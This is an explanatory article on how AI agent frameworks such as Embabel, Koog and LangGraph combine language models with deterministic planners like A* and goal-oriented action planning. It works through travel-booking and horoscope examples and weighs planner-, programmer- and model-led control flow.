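# Combining language models with deterministic planners in AI agent frameworks

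## Agents, control flow and planning algorithms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. An AI agent uses an LLM to carry out a task with several steps, in which the system also looks things up, calls outside services and responds to the results. In most agents, either a programmer sets the order of the steps beforehand or the LLM chooses each step as it goes. A third option is to have a planner set the order and the LLM do the work within each step. A planner is a conventional search algorithm, of a kind researchers have studied since the 1960s, that looks for a sequence of steps leading from the present situation to a goal. Embabel, a framework for the programming languages Java and Kotlin, uses a planner in this way.

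### What a call to a language model returns

An LLM builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in that vocabulary the model computes a score, which measures how well the token would continue the text so far. Another piece of software, the decoder, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It appends that token to the text, and the cycle starts again. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities is

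```
p(i) = exp(score(i) / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score(j) / T)
```

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the developer can often choose. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case from customer support, with four possible continuations: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the probabilities come out at 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution (at T = 0.5 the first option gets 86.9%) and a higher one flattens it. If the decoder draws at random from the distribution at T = 1, about one run in five escalates the case, although the prompt, the model and the scores are the same every time.

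A developer can turn off the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which in most systems makes the decoder always take the top token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but two runs can still differ. Providers process many users' prompts together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different scores, and where two tokens are nearly tied, the top one can change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small model alone and then in batches of 32. At one common numerical precision, the top token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions, or about 1%. Even one changed token alters the text that every later token continues. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed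 somewhere between the two conditions before the researchers applied their remedy. Operators can configure servers to avoid the effect, but this roughly halves their speed.

A language model only outputs tokens, so to let it act, a developer describes a set of tools in the prompt, such as a flight search and the arguments it needs. The model can then produce a short structured text instead of prose, naming a tool and filling in its arguments. Ordinary code reads that text, runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. Small differences between tokens matter much more here than in a chat. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a database query selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active or pending" in another, so the two runs return different customers.

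### What a framework adds, and where control flow can sit

An agent framework is software that calls the models, parses their tool requests, passes results from one step to the next and retries when something fails, so developers don't have to write that code themselves. In *Embabel Agent Release*, the manual for the Embabel framework, Johnson, Hein-Heifetz and colleagues give some less obvious reasons to use one, such as running easy steps on a cheap local model and inserting checks at any point in the flow. But Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a widely read guide from December 2024, advises developers to start without a framework, because the extra layers can hide the prompts and responses and make faults harder to find.

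Frameworks differ most in where they put control flow, meaning the order in which steps run and the rules that decide that order. Suppose an employee writes, "Get me to Lisbon for the conference on 12 May, and keep it under 600 euros."

In a fixed workflow, a programmer writes the steps in advance. The code uses an LLM to extract the dates and budget from the message, searches for flights, searches for hotels, shows the employee the best pair and books it once they approve. The workflow can branch ("if no flight fits the budget, try the day before"), but only in ways the programmer anticipated. Many frameworks let developers define these steps as a graph. In LangGraph, for instance, the nodes are functions and the edges are the rules for moving between them.

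In a model-led design, the programmer supplies the tools and some instructions, and the LLM decides after each result what to do next. It may check hotels first, look at trains, ask the employee a question, or stop early. Anthropic's guide reserves the word "agent" for these systems and calls systems with fixed control flow "workflows". Both terms are now widely used, although a system that relies on a planner doesn't clearly fit either one.

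In a planner-led design, the programmer writes the steps and declares what each one needs and produces, but does not set their order. When the request arrives, the planner searches for a sequence of steps that ends in a booked trip. According to InfoQ's *Embabel Agent Framework Reaches 1.0*, Embabel differs from LangGraph in that its planner can combine actions into sequences that no developer defined. The LLM still reads the message and compares the hotels, but it affects which declared step comes next only through the results it returns.

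These approaches overlap in practice. A step in a planner-led system can contain a small model-led agent, an LLM with its own tools. Embabel also lets a developer mix planning with fixed routing. Koog, a framework from the software company JetBrains, builds its agents around features of the Kotlin language.

### The planning problem

Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, state the classical planning problem compactly. The world is in some state and stays there until the one agent in it acts. The task is to find a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one that satisfies the goal. To write such a problem down, a programmer needs

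- a start state, which is the set of conditions that are true now;
- a goal, which is a set of conditions that should be true at the end;
- a list of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before it can run), effects (what it makes true and what it makes false) and a cost.

An action can run only in a state that contains all its preconditions. Running it gives a new state by the following rule:

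```
next state = (current state − what the action removes) + what the action adds
```

A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing the goal, where each action can run in the state left by the previous one. The plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs.

In a simplified version of the Lisbon trip, the start state is {dates known, money available}, the goal is {ticket booked}, and there are three actions.

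| Action | Needs | Removes | Adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search flights | dates known | nothing | flight list | 1 |
| Book a flight | flight list, money available | money available | ticket booked | 2 |
| Use the company travel desk | dates known, money available | money available | ticket booked | 8 |

Booking a flight cannot come first, because there is no flight list yet. Searching can, and it leads to the state {dates known, money available, flight list}. Booking is then possible. It removes "money available" and adds "ticket booked", so the final state is {dates known, flight list, ticket booked}, which satisfies the goal. With "money available" removed, no plan can go on to book a second ticket. Using the travel desk also reaches the goal, in one step. Both plans are valid, and the planner chooses the longer one only because its total cost is lower (3 against 8).

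The rule assumes that an action changes nothing except what its description lists. Without this assumption, a programmer would have to list every condition that each action leaves unchanged, such as that searching for flights doesn't affect the dates or the money available. Early planning researchers called this difficulty the frame problem. The assumption also means that a plan is reliable only if the descriptions are accurate and complete. If a flight search can return no results but its description omits that possibility, the planner will assume that the search always produces a list of flights.

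### A* and its guarantee

With three actions a person can find the best plan by looking. With more, the number of states grows quickly: twenty yes-or-no conditions already allow about a million. The standard remedy is A* (pronounced "A-star"), a search method that many people know from route-finding on maps. In planning, the places on the map are states of the world and the roads between them are actions. For each state n that it has reached but not yet explored, A* computes

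```
f(n) = g(n) + h(n)
```

where g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost that remains from n to the goal. It always explores the state with the lowest f next, and it stops when the state it takes up satisfies the goal.

In the Lisbon example, the lowest-cost action that yields a ticket has a cost of 2, so a safe estimate is h = 2 for every state without a ticket and h = 0 for every state with one. From the start, A* can reach the state after a flight search (g = 1, h = 2, f = 3) and the state after a call to the travel desk (g = 8, h = 0, f = 8). It explores the first, finds that booking a flight leads to a ticket with g = 3 and h = 0, and stops without exploring what might follow the call to the travel desk.

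A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan only if h never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose h were 10 for the state with the flight list, where the true remaining cost is 2. That state's f would be 11, so A* would choose the travel desk at 8 instead, find that the goal holds, and stop with a plan that costs 5 more than necessary. Setting h to zero everywhere preserves the guarantee, but A* then searches by past cost alone and explores more states than it has to. Even with a sound h, the guarantee applies only to the costs the programmer entered, and does not cover whether 8 is a reasonable cost for the travel desk.

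### From the General Problem Solver to agent frameworks

The idea of chaining actions by what they need and what they achieve goes back to the General Problem Solver, which Herbert Simon, Cliff Shaw and Allen Newell wrote in 1957. It compared the current situation with the goal, found a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), from the Stanford Research Institute, combined that strategy with a logical description of the world and gave each action preconditions, an "add list" and a "delete list", the source of the update rule above. Nilsson and Fikes wrote the program for Shakey, a wheeled robot whose project also produced A*. As they recall, the state after an action often differed from the one the planner expected, so they built a monitor that checked after each step whether the rest of the plan could still work and called for a new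 plan if it could not.

Game developers adopted the method in the 2000s. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes how the shooter *F.E.A.R.* used it for enemy soldiers, under the name goal-oriented action planning (GOAP). In the studio's previous games, programmers had written every transition between behaviours by hand. A late request for characters to switch on the light in dark rooms had forced them to revisit the code inside every goal. Orkin argues that with a planner they could have added one action and one precondition. GOAP gave every action a cost, so that A* could choose between plans, and replaced the add and delete lists with a fixed table of variables, in which a new value overwrites the old one. It also replanned when an action failed. A soldier who found a door blocked would try to kick it in and, if that failed, dive through the window. Embabel brought GOAP to agent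 frameworks in 2025, with actions that call LLMs instead of playing animations. Version 1.0 followed in August 2026.

### Deterministic, explainable, predictable

Explainability, control and predictability are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. People who favour planners for agents tend to praise them in terms that make these properties sound interchangeable. Johnson and colleagues, for example, list explainability among the reasons for using a framework and promise "greater control and predictability" a few lines later.

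A system is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same inputs. A* is deterministic as long as it breaks ties by a fixed rule. A system that contains a deterministic planner may still not be deterministic as a whole. If an LLM reads the Lisbon message and returns 11 May in one run and 12 May in the next, the planner receives different inputs and may plan different trips.

A system is *explainable* if a person can get a true account of why it took a particular step. Johnson and colleagues phrase this as the question "Why were choices made in solving a problem?" For a planner, this account is short. For example, it used the travel desk because the goal was a ticket, the flight list was missing, and no available action had a lower cost. For an LLM, the corresponding account is a very long series of multiplications. Even if the operator has removed every source of variation,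 a person who repeats them exactly does not learn why the LLM took the step.

A system is *predictable* if a person can say in advance what it will do, or at least within what limits it will stay. A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003) recommends planning for game characters partly because it produces "less repetitive, predictable behavior". Even when the search is deterministic, the player can be surprised because they cannot foresee which actions will be available when the soldier reaches the door. Explanations don't make a system predictable either, since they usually come afterwards. The log can show why the booking went to the travel desk, but the employee could have known this beforehand only by knowing that the flight search would fail.

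An agent can also be predictable without being deterministic. Suppose an LLM words an employee's confirmation email differently on every run, but the code around it allows only one email, to that employee's own address. Anyone who has read the code knows who will receive the email, even though nobody can predict its exact wording.

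## How a planner-led framework turns a request into actions

An Embabel run starts with a request and ends when a goal holds, or when the planner can find no way to reach it. In between, the framework repeats a short loop:

```
choose a goal
repeat:
    read the world state
    if the goal holds, stop
    compute a plan from this state to the goal
    run the first action of that plan
```

Embabel works out the world state, meaning the conditions that hold at that moment, mostly from the *blackboard*. The blackboard is a shared store of the objects the run has produced so far, such as the user's message or a list of flights. Each action takes its inputs from the blackboard and puts its result there.

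Computing a whole plan, running one action and planning again adds little overhead, because a search over a handful of actions takes almost no computation compared with a call to an LLM. Because Embabel replans after every action, not just when a plan has failed as Shakey's monitor did, it can also switch to a better plan as soon as one becomes available. Embabel's *Invoking an Agent* likens this to the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making from military strategy. By default, actions run one at a time. Developers can switch on a concurrent mode, described in Embabel's *The AgentProcess*, which runs independent actions side by side and replans once all of them have finished.

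### Choosing the agent and the goal

A* needs a goal, which it cannot derive from an English sentence. Embabel has three execution modes, which differ in how the system gets from a request to a goal.

In *focused* mode, the developer's own code makes the choice, and no LLM takes part in it. For example, the developer of a travel website knows that a user who submits a form with cities and dates wants an itinerary, so the code that handles the form can request a `TravelPlan` object from the platform. The platform runs the first agent it finds with a goal that produces this type, even if other agents also produce it. If there is no such agent, the call fails with an error. Embabel recommends focused mode as the most deterministic way to start an agent, and web applications usually use it.

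In *closed* mode, the platform receives a free-text request, such as "Find a horoscope for Alice who is a Scorpio". An LLM acting as the ranker scores every registered agent between 0 and 1 by how well the agent fits the request. The highest-scoring agent runs and can use only its own actions and goals.

In *open* mode, the ranker scores the goals of all agents together instead of scoring the agents. Embabel then builds a new agent for the winning goal from any actions on the platform. If one team has written a hotel search and another has written a travel budget check, a plan for the Lisbon trip can use both, even though neither team wrote code to connect them. Embabel calls open mode "the most powerful, but least deterministic".

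Both modes that use a ranker apply a minimum score. The sample configuration sets it to 0.6 for agents and for goals, and a developer can override it for a single request. If nothing reaches the minimum, the platform raises an error that includes the full ranking, and the application can respond with a fallback message or a question to the user. An LLM assigns the scores, so the same request may score differently on another run. A developer can check the scores first with a command in Embabel's shell that prints the ranking of goals without running anything.

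Open mode has one more check, the GoalChoiceApprover, which is ordinary code that can veto the chosen goal before the run starts. A ready-made version accepts only goals that score above a given number (0.8 in the documentation's example). A developer can also write one that ignores the score and, for instance, refuses every goal with "dangerous" in its name until a person has approved it. Such a rule is a much firmer limit than the minimum score, which a wrong goal would pass if the model scored it highly. But the documentation's example of open mode uses an approver that accepts every goal, so a developer who copies it has no veto. The call for closed mode doesn't take an approver.

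The numbers and calls above come from the June 2026 documentation, two months before version 1.0. The project's September 2026 README still describes the same three modes, the approver, and the rule that the platform stops if no goal fits well enough.

### Reading preconditions from method signatures

In the Lisbon example, a programmer listed by hand what each action needs and adds. Embabel gets most of this from the code. Every method in Java or Kotlin has a signature, which gives the types of its inputs and of its result. For example:

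```
@Action
Horoscope retrieveHoroscope(StarPerson starPerson)
```

Embabel infers a precondition (a StarPerson must be on the blackboard) and an effect (a Horoscope will be there afterwards) from this line. The method is one of four actions in StarNewsFinder, the example Johnson and colleagues use to introduce the framework. StarNewsFinder reads a user's message, looks up their horoscope, finds news stories that suit it, and writes something amusing about the result.

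| Action | Needs | Adds | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| extractStarPerson | UserInput | StarPerson | an LLM, which picks out the name and star sign |
| retrieveHoroscope | StarPerson | Horoscope | an ordinary service, with no LLM |
| findNewsStories | StarPerson, Horoscope | RelevantNewsStories | an LLM with web search |
| writeup | StarPerson, Horoscope, RelevantNewsStories | Writeup | an LLM at a high temperature (0.9) |

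Some of these methods also take an object through which they call the LLM. The framework supplies this object, so it doesn't affect planning. The last method also has the annotation @AchievesGoal, which means that the run is complete once a Writeup exists.

With these types, the actions can run in only one order. A Writeup requires stories, the stories require a horoscope, the horoscope requires a person, and the person has to come from the user's message. A programmer could therefore get the same behaviour as the published example by calling the four methods one after another. The planner becomes useful when the starting point or the list of actions changes. For example, the version of StarNewsFinder in the Embabel README lets other software start the agent with either a message or a finished StarPerson. Given a StarPerson, the planner skips the extraction and starts with the horoscope,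 without a programmer having to write a conditional for that case.

Types describe the world only coarsely, though. The condition "a Horoscope exists" is true even if the horoscope is for the wrong sign or for yesterday. In *Clarification on Planning Logic and Maven Central Plans*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, a maintainer explains that Embabel infers most conditions from the flow of data types and that developers can add named conditions for the rest. One of the documentation's examples handles an issue reported in a software project, and one of its actions runs only if the issue's urgency is above zero. An LLM sets the urgency during the run, so it becomes a fact in the world state only after the LLM's assessment reaches the blackboard. This is another reason to replan after every action.

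A small change to StarNewsFinder affects planning when the user's message is incomplete. In version 0.3.3 of the manual, the extraction step calls createObject, which asks the LLM for a complete StarPerson. If the message contains no star sign, the LLM may make one up. The Java code in the newer README calls createObjectIfPossible instead, which allows the step to return nothing. The blackboard then has no StarPerson, and the planner has to find another way to get one. A developer could provide an action that asks the user.

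### A search with two routes to the horoscope

Suppose a developer adds a fifth action, composeHoroscope, so that the planner has a choice. It also takes a StarPerson and returns a Horoscope, but it has an LLM look up the planets' positions and write the text, which is slower and costs more. Embabel's costs range from 0 to 1, and the values below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Invented cost |
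|---|---|
| extractStarPerson | 0.2 |
| retrieveHoroscope | 0.1 |
| composeHoroscope | 0.6 |
| findNewsStories | 0.3 |
| writeup | 0.3 |

Only writeup can produce a Writeup, and it has a cost of 0.3, so h = 0.3 never overestimates the remaining cost from a state without a Writeup. Once there is one, h = 0. Each row below shows the state A* explores at each step and the states it can reach from there.

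| State explored | g | h | f | Reachable next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserInput only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | StarPerson, at g = 0.2 |
| with StarPerson | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Horoscope, at g = 0.3 (service) or g = 0.8 (LLM) |
| with Horoscope | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | RelevantNewsStories, at g = 0.6 |
| with RelevantNewsStories | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Writeup, at g = 0.9 |
| with Writeup | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | the goal holds, so the search stops |

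In the second row, the planner chooses between two horoscope actions. Both lead to the same state, because the planner records only that a Horoscope exists. A* picks the lower-cost action, so the plan costs 0.9 instead of the 1.4 it would cost with composeHoroscope. The maintainer in the GitHub discussion confirms that cost decides between methods with identical signatures. Whether the LLM would write a better horoscope affects the choice only if the developer has lowered that action's cost to reflect its quality.

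So far only the planner has run. The platform now runs extractStarPerson, and the LLM returns the name Alice and the star sign Scorpio. The planner reads the blackboard again, searches from the new state and finds the remaining three steps at a cost of 0.7. The platform then calls the horoscope service.

If the service is down, no Horoscope reaches the blackboard, and the planner has to try again. If nothing else has changed, a deterministic planner gets the same state and costs, so it returns the same plan and sends the platform back to the unavailable service. To choose the other route, the planner needs a record of the failure in the world state.

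Embabel gives developers several ways to provide one. An action can throw an error called ReplanRequestedException, which tells the agent to update the blackboard and plan again. Suppose that the update puts an object of type ServiceOutage there. Embabel's *Annotation model* describes methods that calculate an action's cost from what is on the blackboard, and here such a method could return 0.1 for retrieveHoroscope in normal times and 0.9 during an outage. From the state with a StarPerson, the two routes now compare like this:

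```
through the service:  0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5
through the LLM:      0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2
```

The new plan starts with composeHoroscope and keeps the last two steps. The developer could instead have given retrieveHoroscope a precondition that forbids it during an outage. But if composeHoroscope then failed too, the planner would have no plan left, whereas a high cost keeps retrieveHoroscope available as a last resort.

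InfoQ presents this kind of recovery as a main attraction of the design, because the planner can find a new path when a tool call fails, even if the developer didn't foresee that branch. The horoscope example suggests a more limited benefit. The developer didn't have to write a branch from the service to the LLM, but did have to write a second action with the same result and make sure the failure would appear in the world state. With only the four original actions, the planner would have no alternative during an outage.

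### Two passes over the finished plan

Once A* has found a sequence of actions, Embabel checks it for steps that the goal doesn't need. Embabel's *Appendix* describes two passes.

The *backward* pass starts from the goal and keeps only the actions that contribute to it. In the horoscope plan, the goal requires a Writeup, so the writeup action stays. It requires stories, a horoscope and a person, so the actions that supply them stay too. If the plan also contained an action that computed Alice's lucky number, the pass would remove it, because no later action uses the number.

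The *forward* pass simulates the plan from the start state and removes actions that make no progress. The documentation gives the test for progress as a line of code, which amounts to this:

```
the action changes the state, and at least one of its effects
    concerns a condition that the goal requires,
    which does not yet have the required value,
    and either gives it that value or removes it from the state
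```

Taken literally, this test is too strict. If StarNewsFinder's goal required only a Writeup, only the writeup action would pass, and the planner would delete the three steps that writeup depends on. The manual shows a plan with all four steps, so either the goal includes conditions besides the final object or the code keeps some actions for other reasons. The documentation doesn't specify which. After both passes, Embabel simulates the shortened plan once more to verify that it reaches the goal, and it returns no plan if none is valid.

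In most cases the passes should find little to remove. If every action has a positive cost and A* returns a plan with the lowest total cost, the plan can't contain an unnecessary step, since removing it would lower the total. The passes matter when some actions have zero cost, or when A* has returned a plan that doesn't have the lowest cost.

Before a run, Embabel can also prune on a larger scale by reducing an agent to the actions that appear in at least one plan for its goals. This is especially useful in open mode, where the agent could otherwise use any action on the platform. According to the documentation, the planner collects all possible plans for each goal before it discards anything. If it kept only the lowest-cost plan, composeHoroscope would already have been removed when the service failed, and the agent couldn't use it to recover.

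### Whether the plan is really the cheapest

According to Embabel's documentation, its planner "efficiently finds the optimal path" to a goal. This holds only if h is never too high, but the documentation's section on the heuristic, the function that computes h, doesn't give a formula.

A common heuristic counts what is still missing. Google's *Class AStarSearchStrategy* documents such a planner for ADK, Google's agent framework. Its heuristic, h, is the number of inputs the goal still lacks, directly or indirectly, and every step costs exactly 1. If each step supplies one missing input, at least h steps remain, so h can't overestimate the number of steps left.

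In Embabel the same count could be much too high, because a step there may cost 0.1 or even nothing. Suppose its planner used h = 1 for one unmet goal condition, and suppose a developer added a shortcut called quickWriteup, which turns a StarPerson directly into a Writeup at an invented cost of 0.9. The full route is cheaper, at 0.9 in total against 1.1 with the shortcut. After the extraction step, A* would compare these two options:

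| Option | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| get the horoscope from the service | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| quickWriteup | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

As with the travel desk in the Lisbon example, the overestimate makes A* return the worse plan. Replanning doesn't correct the mistake, because the next search makes the same comparison. With h = 0.3, the value from the earlier trace, the option with the service has an f of 0.6, and the search finds the better plan.

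The error wouldn't show in every agent. With only the two horoscope actions, both routes pass through the same state, and A* would keep the lower-cost one even with h = 1. An overestimate can change the plan only when the routes have different shapes, such as one high-cost step against three low-cost ones. A planner can rule this out by setting h to zero, and the longer search would hardly be noticeable with the few dozen actions of a typical agent. If an agent has such routes, it makes sense for its developer to test whether the planner picks the lower-cost one.

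### Utility and Hybrid: useful steps that no goal requires

GOAP has no natural way to express that a step is worth taking if its cost is low. Suppose a developer adds an action to StarNewsFinder that looks up Alice's hobbies at a cost of 0.1, which would probably improve the article. Because writeup doesn't take hobbies as an input, the action only adds to a plan's cost, and A* never includes it. The developer can make hobbies an input of writeup, but then every plan must include the lookup, and the agent can't write an article for someone whose hobbies are unknown.

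Embabel offers other planners for such cases, and the same actions can run under any of them. The simplest is the Utility planner. A developer gives each action a value as well as a cost, both between 0 and 1. At every step, the planner looks at the actions whose preconditions hold and picks the one with the highest

```
net value = value − cost
```

It doesn't look further ahead than that. Embabel's *Choosing a Planner* recommends it for systems that react to events and have no fixed end product. In the documentation's example, the one with the urgency condition, somebody reports an issue, one action stores it, another has an LLM assess it, and a third deals with it if it is urgent. If the issue is already in the database, the storing action returns nothing, and the later actions have nothing to work on. Embabel supplies a goal for such processes called Nirvana, which nothing can satisfy,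 so the planner keeps picking actions until none is available.

A developer can also combine this planner with fixed branches. In an example for a support desk, ordinary code sorts each ticket into one of three classes, each with its own action. The code marks a ticket as critical if its text contains the letters "down". This rule is deterministic and easy to read, but it also matches "download", so a customer who writes that they cannot download an invoice will trigger an alert to the engineer on call.

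Picking the best next action works badly when the agent has to produce a specific end product. If the goal is a finished report and no single action produces it from the current state, the Utility planner finds no plan and stops at the first step. With Nirvana as the goal, it reaches the report but then continues with whatever other actions are available. With the Hybrid planner, the developer gives the agent both Nirvana and a real goal. At every step, the planner makes a plan for each and chooses the one with the higher net value. Once the real goal is met, its plan is empty and has a net value of 0.

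Take a process that handles complaints, with invented numbers again. Each action can run only once, and the real goal is a decision.

| Action | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's history | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Search for similar complaints | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Assess the complaint with an LLM | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Turn the assessment into a decision | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
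| Refresh the monthly statistics | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The assessment needs only the complaint, so it could run immediately. GOAP would run it first because the lowest-cost plan is to assess and decide, and the LLM would have to judge the complaint without the history. Under Hybrid, the two lookups run first because they have higher net values. The LLM then assesses the complaint, which allows the decision to run next. The empty plan then has a higher net value (0) than refreshing the statistics (−0.3), so the process ends. The Utility planner with Nirvana alone would have refreshed the statistics too.

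Embabel is supposed to stop the process as soon as it reaches the real goal. Under the planner's rule for comparing plans, this happens only if every remaining action has a negative net value. If refreshing the statistics had a net value of 0.1, the planner would choose that over the empty plan and run it before stopping. The values also determine how much information the LLM has when it makes its assessment. If the assessment had a value of 1.0, its net value would be 0.6, and it would run before the search for similar complaints, without the results of that search. The documentation therefore instructs developers to give information gathering the highest values and the final steps lower ones, which means that developers in effect set the order of the steps through the values they choose.

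All of these planners are ordinary algorithms. A fourth option, the Supervisor, leaves the choice of the next action to an LLM.

### Koog's planner: belief and result

JetBrains' Koog also has a GOAP planner, alongside planners in which an LLM writes the plan. Koog's *Planner agents* describes a loop that closely resembles Embabel's: make or update the plan, run one step, check whether the goal holds, and repeat if it does not. The main difference is that Embabel infers most of an action's preconditions and effects from types, whereas Koog developers write them as code.

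The developer first defines the state as a set of named fields, then defines each action as four functions. One checks whether the action can run in a given state, and another returns its cost. A third, the *belief*, returns the predicted state after the action. The fourth performs the action and returns the actual resulting state. A* uses the belief while it searches, but only the fourth function's result becomes part of the real state.

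Koog's *GOAP agents* illustrates this with a difficult task that may fail:

```
precondition:  the task is not complete
belief:        the task is complete
cost:          5.0
result:        the task is complete only if the work succeeded;
               the number of attempts goes up by one
```

Beliefs are deliberately optimistic, because if the planner expected the task to fail, no plan that includes it could reach the goal. When the attempt does fail, the state correctly records that the task is incomplete, and the planner searches again. The task's precondition still holds, its cost is still 5.0, and it is still expected to succeed, so the planner chooses it again, as Embabel's planner would with the horoscope service. The counter goes up each time, but nothing in the example reads it. If the task is the only way to reach the goal and keeps failing, the agent repeats it until it reaches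 its iteration limit, which Koog's sample code sets to 20.

The attempt counter becomes useful if the cost depends on it. Koog lets a developer calculate costs from the state, and they needn't lie between 0 and 1. In one of its examples, an operation costs 1.0 or 10.0 depending on an earlier optimisation. With a cost of 5.0 × (attempts + 1), the difficult task would cost 5 at first, 10 after one failure and 15 after two. If another route to the goal costs 12, the planner would switch to it after the second failure.

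Embabel has the same distinction but doesn't name it. The signature of retrieveHoroscope is the prediction, and the object on the blackboard is the result. A belief can express more than a type can, for example that a revision will raise a quality score from 6 to 8. But a belief is easier to get wrong, because nothing forces it to agree with the work, which is a separate piece of code. If a developer sets the field "reviewed" in the belief but forgets to set it in the work, the program compiles, the plan looks correct, and the agent reviews the same text over and over. In Embabel, the compiler rejects a method that declares a Horoscope as its return type but returns an object of another type.

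Koog also lets the developer define the heuristic as part of the goal. This resolves the question left open in Embabel's documentation, but it makes the developer responsible for keeping the estimate low enough.

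## Three views on who should choose the next step

In GOAP, a planner chooses the next step. Many people who build agents think the programmer or the LLM should choose it instead. The disagreement is partly about priorities, since a bank that must justify every refund has different needs from an analyst exploring a new market. It is also about facts, such as how well current LLMs plan.

### The case for the planner

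Rod Johnson, the founder of Embabel, also created Spring, a framework that Java developers have used to build business software since 2003. His argument starts with the companies that own such software. They already have working code for their business rules and want LLMs to use it without losing track of what happens. Tessl's *Why AI Coding Agents Could Wreck Your Codebase* (2026), a summary of an interview with Johnson, puts traceability first. An auditor can later see which plan GOAP made and which conditions led to it. According to Tessl, GOAP's planning is also reproducible in a way that an LLM's cannot be.

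Embabel also claims in its user guide that the planner can complete tasks nobody programmed "by combining known steps in a novel order". This is compatible with traceability because every step is still a method that a developer wrote and a company could review.

Johnson's case doesn't depend on LLMs being bad at planning. Coding agents write about 95% of his code, although he watches their changes and often stops them to correct the design. Embabel's guide also addresses whether LLMs are already smart enough to do without a framework. Its reasons for still using one include explainability, the freedom to mix models, and the risk that LLMs get confused between tools. Of these three reasons, only the last would no longer hold if LLMs became excellent planners.

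In the 2026 paper *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues from Colorado State University and J.P. Morgan do start from the weakness of LLMs. They advise against giving an LLM agent a long task and propose that a planner decide which agents to call and in what order, with each call counting as one action. Their example is also a conference trip. The programmer describes the trip in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard notation for planning problems, and the planner returns steps such as "book a flight" and "book a hotel". An LLM agent then carries out each step by searching the booking sites and choosing a particular flight or room.

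The planner in this design works from a deliberately sparse description of the world. If the description included every airline, departure time and layover, the problem could become too large to solve. But leaving out these details means that a choice made for one step can make a later step impossible, a problem robotics researchers know well. A robot can pick up a cup in many ways, and some of them prevent it from putting the cup down where the next step requires. Similarly, a flight that looks fine on its own may land after the last taxi has gone. Daneshi and colleagues therefore show each agent the later steps of the plan, so that an agent booking a flight can choose one that fits those steps. They argue that LLMs are unusually good at this because they can fill in missing details from context. In their system, one general booking agent handles flights, taxis and hotels, and only its input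 text changes.

The demonstration by Daneshi and colleagues shows that the arrangement can work, but not that it works better than letting an LLM order the same bookings. They say the demonstration doesn't begin to address the main challenges they list, including the planner's reliance on agents that may misreport the state of the world. The study they cite to show that LLMs can't plan is from 2023, several generations of models ago.

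A more general problem for the planner's supporters is that the planner can combine approved actions into a sequence that nobody foresaw or reviewed. Suppose a developer adds an action to the Lisbon example that cancels a trip and refunds the money. The action requires a booked trip and adds the condition "money available". An employee who has spent the year's travel budget now asks for a ticket to Lisbon. The planner can't book one until money is available, so it cancels the employee's June trip to Oslo and then books Lisbon. The company approved both actions, and the log accurately records why each one ran. The developer could have prevented this by requiring the employee's consent before any cancellation, but only if they had foreseen the problem.

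### The case for the programmer

In a fixed workflow, this sequence could happen only if somebody had written it. A reviewer can read every possible path before the system goes live. In LangGraph, the best-known framework of this kind, the nodes share a record of the run so far, which the documentation from LangChain, the company behind it, calls the state. Each node reads the state, does some work and returns updates to it. The edges between nodes can be fixed or conditional. The Lisbon trip might look like this:

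```
read request      →  search flights
search flights    →  search hotels       if a flight fits the budget
                  →  ask the employee    if none does
ask the employee  →  search flights
search hotels     →  propose a trip
propose a trip    →  book                if the employee approves
                  →  search flights      if the employee declines
```

Only one arrow leads to "book", and it requires approval. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the system never books a trip without approval, whatever the LLM writes inside the nodes. With a planner, the reviewer would have to check the preconditions of the booking action and of every action that can satisfy them. LangGraph can also save the state during a run, so the workflow can pause for days until the employee answers.

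The graph doesn't always determine the path, though. Nodes and edges are ordinary functions, and either can call an LLM. An edge could check whether a flight fits the budget by comparing two numbers or by asking an LLM. LangGraph's Command construct also lets a node pick its own successor, so a reviewer may have to read the nodes as well as the edges. LangChain's *How to think about agent frameworks* describes a graph's structure as declared in advance but the path through it as potentially "completely dynamic". Whether a LangGraph application is a fixed workflow in practice depends on the conditions its developer writes.

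In *Planning for Agents* (2024), Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, describes writing the path in code as engineers doing the planning for the LLM. They use code because the LLM might ignore or misunderstand the same steps in a prompt. Chase's example is AlphaCodium, a system for programming problems that has the LLM write tests first, then a solution, then more tests. This sequence encodes its designers' knowledge of writing software and would not help an LLM write an essay.

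LangChain also argues that, in its experience, agents fail more often because the LLM received the wrong context than because the LLM was too weak. A programmer who writes the workflow decides exactly what context each LLM call receives. This is a good reason not to leave everything to one long conversation with an LLM, but it doesn't favour workflows over planners, since an Embabel developer also writes the prompt inside each action.

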